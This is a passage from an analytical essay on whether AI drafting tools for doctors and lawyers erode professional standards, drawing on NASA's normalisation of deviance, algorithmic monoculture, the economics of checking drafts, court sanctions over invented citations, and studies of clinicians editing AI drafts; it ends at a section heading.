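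In this account, the first acceptance of a deviation matters most. The shuttle's design did not allow for any O-ring damage, but after the first incident engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, that decision set a precedent. Engineers then took later damage as evidence that the design was behaving as predicted, and their experience base stretched like "an elastic waistband" to hold larger deviations.

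In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing the two accidents, Vaughan describes three kinds of warning that engineers discounted. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by flights with little or none. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur, and some became routine through repetition. Schedule pressure also favoured flying. Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it, as at NASA, where senior reviewers depended on the project engineers' own analyses.

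The parallels with drafting are close. A doctor who finds a gap on Monday may see forty good drafts before the next one. A supervisor who reads the signed note sees neither the draft nor the conversation. Serious harm may also be far too rare for any one doctor to notice. In the fifth year of the example, each doctor signs 120 notes without the bladder answer. If one such gap in 10,000 leads to serious harm, the group as a whole would have slightly more than one case a year, but each doctor would wait about 83 years for a first case and could reasonably think the gap harmless.

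Other writers have applied Vaughan's idea to health care. *Adverse Moral Selection* summarises work by Banja, who found that serious departures from standards can persist for years, typically under pressure to perform and rarely from malice. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study in hospitals, one participant recalled a clinician who had arrived to find the local process for requesting blood oddly loose, but said that after a while "you just accept" it. This second-hand account shows that newcomers can adjust in this way, but it doesn't show how often they do.

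Some evidence of lighter checking comes from programming. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the second, and the number of comments per review fell by 22 percent from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. But the AI-written code may have improved, in which case some of the change was sensible.

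Catching an error can also restore attention. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, said that a nonexistent article cited by the AI "snapped me out of it". General warnings seem to do less. Scientific American reports an experiment in which students checked an AI's summaries more often after a warning about them, but did not check its mathematics significantly more after a similar warning. Drift should therefore be greatest where errors stay hidden, as omissions of findings from notes usually do.

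The NASA case has limits as evidence. Accident investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, so they don't examine the many organisations that relaxed a rule without harm. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* points out that Vaughan wrote most of the relevant chapter of the board's report, so the report is not independent support for her view. A profession also differs from NASA in that it consists of thousands of separate offices. Some will keep the older habit, and their documents can remind the others what is missing.

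### When every draft has the same gap

That protection works only if colleagues don't all leave out the same thing at once. If ten doctors each leave the bladder answer out of one note in ten, an expert who reads one note from each will find the answer in about nine, and the note without it will stand out. If all ten use a scribe that drops the answer, the expert may not find it in any of the notes.

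Computer scientists call reliance on a single shared system *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that this reliance can do harm even when the system is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other, using either their own judgment or a shared, more accurate ranking. If both use the ranking, the second firm hires the next candidate on a list that may be wrong, whereas an independent assessment might have corrected the mistake. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by using the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet together they make worse hires than if both had used their own judgment.

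The proof depends on two firms being unable to hire the same person, and clinics have no equivalent constraint. Its point about the value of an independent second look still applies, however. A hospital doctor is a poor check on a family doctor's notes if both use AI scribes that omit the same findings. Two opposing lawyers using the same tool might both miss an argument, and the judge would then never hear it.

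Buying from different vendors may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random, and the more accurate models shared more errors. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data and found that much of the excess agreement disappears after adjusting for the difficulty of each question. They add that this adjustment can mask the similarity of very similar models, because any question they all get wrong looks hard. The reason for the agreement hardly matters to the drift argument, because if every scribe drops a finding that is difficult to capture, colleagues' notes will still lack it. But the 60 percent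 figure does not transfer directly, because a wrong answer in a test is a different kind of error from an omission in a summary.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that most objections to monoculture fail or are not decisive. They add that faults may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one system. They write mainly about hiring, but the point applies well to notes. One software update could restore the bladder answer to every draft, whereas a hundred doctors who forgot it would each need reminding. But someone has to find the gap first, which is difficult when a scribe keeps no recordings.

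Software design can also act as regulation, because it can change every draft at once. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, borrows the phrase "code is law" from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that software constrains behaviour much as legal rules do. Aiersilan argues that the training data and interface of a clinical AI system direct the doctor's attention, and so reshape the standard of care before any formal rule does. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, similarly argue that interface design affects how judges use text from language models.

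Aiersilan's paper is conceptual and concerns diagnosis, but the argument may fit drafting even better. In the example, the new template increased the share of notes without the answer by 30 percentage points, a larger increase than two years of declining attention had caused. A professional body would normally have to give reasons for dropping the bladder question from its guidance, but a vendor could drop it from a template because customers had complained about long notes. If the vendor then trained the next version on signed notes, those notes could reinforce the omission. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models this kind of feedback for writing style, though not for content, and finds that retraining on users' text can shift the norm those users share.

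Aiersilan proposes an interface that makes doctors justify accepting or overriding the AI's output. That might slow the drift in standards, but it might also become a formality. NASA's launch reviews required signatures from everyone responsible, yet the agency approved flights with known faults for years.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Lighter checking can be the right response to a better tool, since checks that find nothing take time away from patients. A check is worth doing if the error rate, multiplied by the chance of finding the error and by the harm it would cause, exceeds the good clinicians could do for patients in the same time.

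In the third year of the example, 40 percent of drafts lack the bladder answer. Suppose that one uncorrected gap in 10,000 causes harm worth $1 million, and that a 30-second check finds every gap and costs $2 of the doctor's time. The check then prevents an average of $40 of harm per draft, so skipping it is hard to defend. If only one gap in a million causes such harm, the benefit is 40 cents and the check wastes money. The break-even rate is one in 200,000, and no doctor could tell from their own patients whether the actual rate was above or below that.

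*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long to check a draft when each additional minute finds less than the one before. In its main example, a reader takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one. A caught error takes ten minutes to repair, and a missed one takes up ten hours. Checking therefore saves time only if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error (five minutes divided by the 590 minutes saved by catching one). Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. By Lijo's formula, it is about four minutes when 2 percent of drafts contain an error and about nine when 5 percent do.

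In both cases, 0.85 percent of the finished documents still contain an error. A better tool makes the work faster but no more accurate until it is good enough to use unchecked. Lighter checking therefore does not prove that quality has fallen. Quality falls when people's confidence grows faster than the tool improves. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks a very unreliable tool makes only a tenth as many errors as it really does saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Someone who overestimates the errors by the same factor loses only about seven minutes.

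If finding an omission took 20 minutes instead of five, the threshold would rise to about 3.4 percent, and even an ideally careful reader would let more omissions through. Software that listed omissions would reduce that time and so improve the notes, even if the drafts stayed the same.

The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the draft considers all the harm an error could cause. A doctor who checks less saves time, but most of the harm from a missed error falls on the patient, so the amount of checking that is rational for a busy doctor may be too little for everyone else. Better tools can make this worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors, and cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

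Users also need a longer run of good drafts than they might expect before they can justify no longer checking. With a threshold of 0.85 percent, Lijo calculates that a user must fully check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95 percent confident that checking is no longer worthwhile. The drafts must be of the same kind, so the doctors in the example would have to start counting again when the vendor introduced its new template.

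### Earlier notes and sceptical courts

The drift argument also depends on documents having been better before. In the example, doctors left the bladder answer out of 20 percent of handwritten notes, so the fifth year looks like a steep decline. If doctors had left it out of 70 percent, the same fifth year would be an improvement. Anyone who claims that drafting tools have lowered quality therefore needs a measurement from before the tools arrived, not just a sample of poor AI-drafted notes.

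Even if notes did get worse, courts might refuse to lower the standard of care to match, as *The T.J. Hooper* and *Bolitho* allow. They would have good reason to refuse when notes omit the bladder answer, since the danger is permanent injury and the precaution is one line of text. They would be more likely to accept a careless custom that only left minor arguments out of memos.

Some lawyers expect AI to raise the standard of care. In Physicians Practice's *How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine* (2026), Olivia Osburn and Robert Botkin argue that AI raises the minimum expected of doctors, and doubt that courts would accept "AI told me so" as a defence. They also worry that doctors will lose skills they no longer practise. Both could happen, because courts can demand more of doctors while doctors' unaided work gets worse.

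However, a court can correct a bad habit only after someone brings a case. With about one serious injury a year among the hundred doctors' patients, and some claims settling privately, many years could pass before a judge considered the missing answer. Until then, the doctors could compare their notes only with their colleagues' notes.

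## The view that personal responsibility will keep the standard where it is

Many judges and regulators expect drafting tools to change how professionals work but not the standard they must meet. On this view, whoever signs a document answers for it, whether they wrote it by hand or edited a draft from a trainee or a machine. According to TheNigeriaLawyer's *Fake Citations*, Sir Colin Birss, the English judge due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls, told a London conference that judges and lawyers are personally responsible for what goes out in their name. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, tells lawyers that their core duty has not changed and that they should treat AI text as "a draft from a first-day clerk".

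Professionals signed other people's drafts long before AI. A partner who signs a trainee's brief answers for any false statement in it, and the trainee's inexperience is a reason to read the brief more closely.

Hardly anyone disputes that the signer is responsible. People who expect standards to drift can agree with that and still predict that signers will check less. To answer them, those who think personal responsibility will maintain the standard need to show either that the rules require a definite amount of checking or that enforcement makes signers check.

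### Rules for whoever signs

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, the main American statement on lawyers' use of generative AI, applies existing duties such as competence, confidentiality and candour to the court. Lawyers may not leave work that calls for professional judgment to the tool alone, but how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts and found its summaries accurate may use it to summarise a larger set without reading them all. The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before submitting one, a lawyer must review the analysis as well as the citations, and correct misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and any failure to include controlling authority.

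Outside court filings, the opinion specifies who must check the tool's work but allows less checking as lawyers gain experience with the tool. That is sensible if the tool is accurate, but it is also how the standard can begin to drift. Much depends on how thoroughly lawyers test the tool first, and the opinion sets no minimum sample size. In Lijo's example, a user needed 352 consecutive drafts without an error to justify no longer checking.

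In February 2026, a working group under Birss at the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, published interim proposals on whether lawyers should have to declare their use of AI. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* proposed that they should not have to do so for statements of case, which set out a party's claim or defence, or for skeleton arguments, the English equivalent of briefs, as long as each document names the legal representative who takes professional responsibility for it. The group thought that AI would soon be so built into legal software that people would struggle to tell when a lawyer had used it. It also worried that naming the tool might suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the tool.

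Garfield Law, a firm that uses AI to produce simple court documents, already works on this principle. The solicitors' regulator required it to designate solicitors who remain accountable for meeting professional standards.

The federal court for northern Texas requires lawyers who use generative AI to write a brief to disclose this on its first page. A magistrate judge in eastern Pennsylvania also wants lawyers to identify the tool and the passages it wrote, and to certify that they have verified every citation. Florida's court rules now require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. A disclosure can help a judge decide which briefs to check first, but not once nearly every brief carries one. A certificate about citations stays useful for longer because it makes lawyers think about checking them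 just before signing.

Most respondents to the English consultation thought existing duties were enough for lawyers' own drafting, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*. The final report, published in October 2026, reached the same conclusion. It made 15 recommendations but rejected both a general declaration by lawyers and a duty to name their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Carolino's (2026) *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* adds that the final report did not recommend making parties ask permission to use AI. Instead, the report recommends a practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements the court rules, to clarify lawyers' responsibility for accuracy and the existing sanctions for misuse.

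The group made an exception for evidence. Its interim report proposed that lawyers declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, even by rephrasing what the witness said. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that, under the final version, witnesses of fact would themselves declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content". Expert witnesses would have to give enough detail about their use of AI for the other side to test their evidence.

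This exception matters beyond the courtroom. A judge can assess a legal argument without knowing who wrote it, but a witness statement has value because it records what one person remembers, in that person's words. A signature shows only that the witness accepts the text, even if they would have put it differently. A clinical note is in some ways closer to a witness statement than to a brief, because it records what a doctor heard and saw, and a court may rely on it years later. When an AI scribe turns "it grips me a bit on the stairs" into "intermittent exertional chest tightness", it rephrases evidence in the way the working group wanted to keep out of trial statements.

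Medical regulators still rely on the personal responsibility of the practitioner who signs. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical licensing boards, advised in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any harm that results. Ahpra, the Australian regulator of health practitioners, expects those who use AI scribes to check that the records are accurate. This is difficult when the scribe keeps no recording. Outside medicine, *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of AI transcription is damaging the integrity of their documents and creating significant risks for family justice.

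### How courts have enforced the duty

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and another signed the resulting brief without checking it. The brief cited cases that did not exist, and the lawyers stood by them even after the airline could not find them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The programmer Simon Willison hoped that the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that hope naive.

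The leading English decision, *Ayinde* (2025), dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on the client's own legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also set out its powers, which the Civil Justice Council summarises as ranging from public admonition and costs orders to striking out the case, starting contempt proceedings and referring the lawyer to the police.

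Penalties rose in 2026. In March the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit imposed a $30,000 fine, and courts in Oregon ordered one lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Another court recommended that the Alabama State Bar find a lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. That recommendation fits the idea of personal responsibility especially well because it treats filing unchecked text as a failure of basic competence.

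Judges have also rejected the usual excuses. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the AI model Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000, ordered a training course, and wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached the conduct rules over one brief but sanctioned only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

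*Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how a court can divide responsibility between a lawyer and a firm. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. The lawyer used an AI search tool to help draft and condense arguments, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without personally verifying the authorities. The cases were real, but some of the quotations and legal propositions were not. When the other side objected, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because it had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer was held personally responsible, but the policy, the training and the delegated citation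 check had not ensured that anyone read the cases properly.

### What the number of cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains the most widely cited count of such cases. His database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It misses any false citation that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). The total was 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate tracker of British cases includes suspected as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*).

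The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Some of the decline may reflect delays in adding cases to the database. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 712 last December. If the figures go by decision date, more than 200 older cases were added late, and the recent quarters will probably grow too.

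Even if the decline is real, sanctions may not be the main cause. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't regard invented citations as a major problem overall. Lawyers can lose their licences, but sanctions don't seem to have deterred them. *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), by the legal software vendor Vaquill AI, uses the same database and counts 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by about 10 October. AI use grew over the same period, so the error rate per brief may have fallen. But Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

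Many of the other cases involve people who represent themselves. They have no professional licence, and the Civil Justice Council points out that judges cannot rely on them as they do on lawyers. Its final report called for urgent work on guidance for these litigants.

### Errors by judges and consultants

Judges have also signed rulings that cite invented law. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings and later explained that staff had used AI to draft them. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. The next month the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as having used AI.

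An appeal can correct a judge's error, but the losing party must first notice it and pay for the appeal. The English judiciary has issued a position statement that allows AI to support court work but not replace judicial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

Consultants usually answer to their clients, and no judge checks their citations. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report, under a contract worth about A$440,000, after an academic found references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model but kept the same recommendations. The recommendations may have been sound, but readers could not judge the analysis behind them by checking only the new references. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on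 AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) described similar errors at another large firm.

### Errors that nobody is likely to report

Opponents can find an invented citation with a quick search, but other faults are harder to see. The Civil Justice Council says biases in AI output may be harder to identify than invented cases. Robert links to a report that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. If that is right, a falling count of fake citations could mean that the remaining errors are harder to find.

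Even an easy check does little good if nobody has a reason to make it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented citations. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Scientists sign their papers too, but most have no opponent who gains by looking up every reference.

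A missing argument in a brief is worse still, since the opponent benefits from keeping quiet. The lawyer in the earlier example, whose $900 fee pays for only three of the five hours a brief needs, saves $600 worth of time by skipping two hours of checking. If one unchecked draft in 50 contains an invented citation and the other side always finds it, a $2,500 sanction costs the lawyer an average of $50 a brief. The fine would have to be as large as the Sixth Circuit's $30,000 to cancel out the saving, though damage to the lawyer's reputation may matter more than either fine. But when nobody reports a missing argument, the expected penalty is close to zero, however large the fine. A missing finding in a clinical note is similar, because the patient rarely reads the note to check for omissions.

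Enforcement may therefore set a minimum standard for citations and leave the rest to habit. The effect would depend on how many errors professionals miss when they do check, which researchers have tested in experiments.

Supporters of personal responsibility can reply that lawyers' duties extend well beyond citations. Opinion 512 expressly covers misleading arguments and missing authority. Courts have begun to enforce these wider duties. In *Leiske*, the cases existed, and the fault was in what the brief said about them. Charlotin's database lists false quotations and misrepresented cases separately from fabricated ones, and some entries involve no fabricated case. Brinsa recounts that the US Justice Department also found misconduct by one of its own lawyers, who concealed the use of AI and blamed invented quotations on a draft filed by mistake. Clients and patients can also sue for negligence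 over an omission, whatever tool produced the draft.

This reply is right about what the rules cover but weaker on detection, because the enforced examples mostly concern statements about published law, which a judge can check against the source. A negligence claim over an omission also raises the question of how carefully a reasonable professional would have read the draft, and many courts decide that partly by looking at what other professionals do. Signing a document makes the signer answerable for it, but if most of the profession has come to read drafts lightly, the signature alone does not require anyone to read them more closely.

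Citations are different because judges have refused to accept common practice as an excuse for a false one. They could treat a missing allergy the same way, but a similar rule for weak arguments is harder to imagine, since good lawyers often disagree about which arguments to include.

### Four questions that divide the three views

The disagreement between the three views comes down to four questions:

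1. Do drafts change the content of what professionals sign? If professionals rewrite drafts freely, the tool mostly saves typing, and drift has little to work on.
2. Are checked drafts as good as the documents that professionals would have written themselves? A duty to use the tool is plausible only if they are better in ways that matter to clients or patients. People who expect care to decline think that checking will miss too much.
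3. Do drafting habits harden into what a profession regards as normal? Supporters of personal responsibility expect the risk of sanctions to keep people checking, while the drift argument assumes that shortcuts spread and new members learn them.
4. Do courts follow habit? If they do, widespread use could turn into a duty to use AI, and widespread skimming could become a defence. If they judge conduct independently, a careless profession could still lose in court.

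## Whether AI drafts change what professionals write

To find out whether a draft changes what professionals sign, researchers need to know what the same people would have written without it. Shan Chen and colleagues came close to this in an experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024. According to Mass General Brigham, the American hospital group behind the study, GPT-4 made up 100 scenarios in which a patient with cancer asks a question. Six radiation oncologists first wrote answers without AI. They later edited answers drafted by GPT-4, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written the drafts. The edited answers were closer in length and content to the drafts than to the answers written without AI.

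The AI drafts were longer than the doctors' own replies, with more background explanation and less direct instruction. The doctors often kept the explanation, which the researchers took as a sign that the doctors valued it. That is plausible, since a busy doctor may leave out an explanation only because it takes too long to type. But anchoring would have the same effect, because doctors may not bother to delete a paragraph they wouldn't have thought worth writing. Researchers could separate the two by removing the explanation from half of the drafts and counting how often doctors add it themselves.

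This early experiment used six doctors, invented patients and a model now several generations old. Newer drafts seem to need less work. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic*, asked six clinicians to rate draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing their source. Drafts from Epic, a supplier of patient-record software, scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from hospital-run systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected to edit the newer drafts less, rating the effort at about 1.4 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.4 for Epic's. If they are right, more of the final text will come from AI as models improve. That would not prove that anchoring is getting stronger, because a good draft may contain what the doctor would have written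 anyway.

### What clinicians do with drafted replies

Outside experiments, clinicians can ignore a draft, and in early pilots they usually did. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies to patients. In three live pilots with GPT-4, staff used 12, 17.5 and 20 percent of the drafts. A follow-up to the second pilot added nurses, and use rose to 35.8 percent, but staff sent only 2.6 percent of the drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff in New York used 19.4 percent of drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, a rate similar to those in the first three pilots. The software in that study drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered.

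Clinicians use few of the drafts they are offered, and they probably choose the ones that already resemble what they want to say. A close match between draft and reply therefore doesn't show that the draft influenced the reply. The doctors in Chen's experiment had to work from every draft, which makes it a better test of anchoring but less representative of ordinary practice.

One trial in the review avoids this selection problem by comparing physicians according to whether they had access to drafts, not whether they used them. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with access wrote significantly longer messages. They spent more time reading and no less time replying. In the trial's examples, they kept the draft's pleasantries but changed its substance, so the draft affected the tone more than the medical advice. A warmer tone would hardly matter to a court, but patients who get used to it may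 find a two-line reply curt.

### Questions that the drafts left out

The content of AI drafts matters more if clinicians start to edit them less. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to primary care patients at a rural American hospital system. A classifier sorted the sentences in each reply by purpose.

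| The reply contains | Clinicians' replies | Drafts from unadapted models |
|---|---|---|
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| A question about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |

Clinicians often asked for more information, whereas the models usually went straight to an assessment and a plan. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medication might require some adjustment in diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

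The percentages have two weaknesses. The drafts came from three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and the best commercial models might ask more questions. Some of the clinicians' replies came from paid experts who had a list of themes to guide them and more time than a working doctor, so busy clinicians may ask fewer questions than the table suggests.

Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated how much editing a draft would save. Their software broke each clinician's reply into sentences, looked for the same content in the draft, and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about the themes, would have cut the editing by 26 percent, compared with 24 percent when one clinician's reply served as the draft for another. Clinicians disagreed especially about whether to include a backup plan, such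 as whom to call if symptoms get worse, because some think it burdens patients more than it helps them. So a draft that differs from a doctor's reply may still be acceptable. The disagreement also means that the drafts would not be replacing a single custom, and that a shared draft could make replies much less varied.

Whoever configures the tool can considerably change what it asks. When given a short explanation of the themes, the small models asked about symptoms in 26 percent of drafts, up from 2 percent. Training them on 144,000 past conversations, by contrast, reduced the share of drafts with treatment plans from 82 to 26 percent but left symptom questions at 2 percent. A hospital that trains its tool on its own doctors' replies may therefore not get one that shares all their habits, since these models did not pick up the habit of asking about symptoms, which is one of the most important.

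No clinician edited these drafts, so the study shows what patients would receive if clinicians sent the drafts without reading them. Ambient scribes are more useful for studying how clinicians edit, because hospitals can store both the draft and the signed note.

### How clinicians change the certainty of a note

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two AI scribes at University of California Health with the notes that clinicians signed. The study covered 62,811 pairs of note sections, such as the history or the assessment. Software matched the sentences in each pair and identified those that clinicians had reworded. The researchers then searched the changed words for 536 hedging terms, mostly words such as "likely" and "maybe" that make a statement less certain.

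Clinicians added hedging to unhedged text in 4,803 sections and removed all hedging in 3,135, about three additions for every two removals. They made the wording less certain in 3,440 sections and more certain in 2,516. Edits made only for taste should roughly balance, so the difference suggests that the drafts often expressed more certainty than the clinicians had. An AI scribe could easily make this mistake because it works from a conversation in everyday language, and doctors may not say aloud the qualifications they would put in a note.

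Part of the pattern has other explanations. Clinicians in an earlier interview study described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection, so some of the hedges may be there to protect the doctor. The edits also lengthened the changed text from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, and longer passages contain more words of every kind. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, hedging terms in that text rose only from about 2.9 to about 3.0 per 100 words. The list of hedging terms also includes "or" and "if", which don't always express doubt. Swaps of one word for another are better evidence because they don't depend on length. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly", and the reverse is not among the ten most common. This supports the idea that clinicians correct overconfident drafts, but the swap occurred only 71 times, so the study doesn't show that they do so often.

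In about 90 percent of sections, clinicians made no hedging-related edit to the text they reworded. That figure excludes sentences they deleted or inserted, so it isn't the share of drafts they accepted unchanged. They deleted 216,199 sentences and inserted 165,939, and the inserted text contained another 77,981 hedging terms. Some of these were heavily rewritten sentences, which the software counted as one deletion and one insertion. Even so, this is far more editing than one would expect if clinicians simply signed whatever the scribe wrote. The totals don't show how the editing was divided among clinicians, so a few could have done much of it while many changed nothing.

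The figures also don't show whether the unedited text was right. If a clinician leaves "pneumonia" in a draft, an X-ray may have confirmed the diagnosis, or the clinician may have skimmed past a guess. To find out, someone would have to check the X-ray or ask another doctor to assess the case independently.

### Whether documents become more alike

Many experiments on whether AI makes texts more alike use essays or stories. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises two well-known ones. In the first, the argumentative essays people wrote with an AI model were less varied as a group. In the second, access to AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but more similar to one another.

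AI drafting can also affect what people argue. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them an AI model. Extensive use of the model was associated with nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral. However, participants chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

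Their second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, each with feedback from an expert, and asked three AI models to revise them. The students' own revisions were small and moved the essays in different directions. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when asked only to correct grammar. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready. A model asked to correct the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, reversing the comparison, and dropped the "perhaps". A lawyer using such a tool to tidy a contract could change a client's obligations without noticing.

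Sometimes the convergence is an improvement. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), AI revision cut the gap in cohesion scores between the least and most coherent thirds of a set of essays from 1.40 points to 0.05, but all of them scored higher than the best third had before. Some experiments find no convergence. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that access to AI changed the similarity of students' texts by a statistically insignificant 0.4 percent, but the students had all worked from the same reading, and their texts were already very similar without AI. An overall similarity score could also miss what matters in a professional document. Two long notes on back pain might score almost the same even if only one recorded the patient's answer about bladder control.

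Peer review is closer to professional work, because experts give opinions that other people rely on. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. AI had written or heavily edited about 21 percent of them. These reviews gave less weight to the clarity and significance of the research and more to whether others could reproduce it and scale it up. Their scores were also a point higher on average. Reviewers who delegate the job may be more lenient anyway, so AI may not explain all of that difference. The change in criteria matters more for standards, since researchers will presumably write for the reviews they expect to get.

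*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) cites a study in which AI-written complaints were nearly as convincing as lawyers' but shorter and less detailed. It also cites a finding that AI contracts tend to be formulaic, with clauses that are missing or do not apply in the relevant legal system. Both findings describe unedited AI drafts, and lawyers might fix many of these problems before signing. If they do not, an expert witness would find it easier to tell a court what a normal contract contains, but that norm would partly reflect what the software tends to write.

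### Longer notes and higher bills

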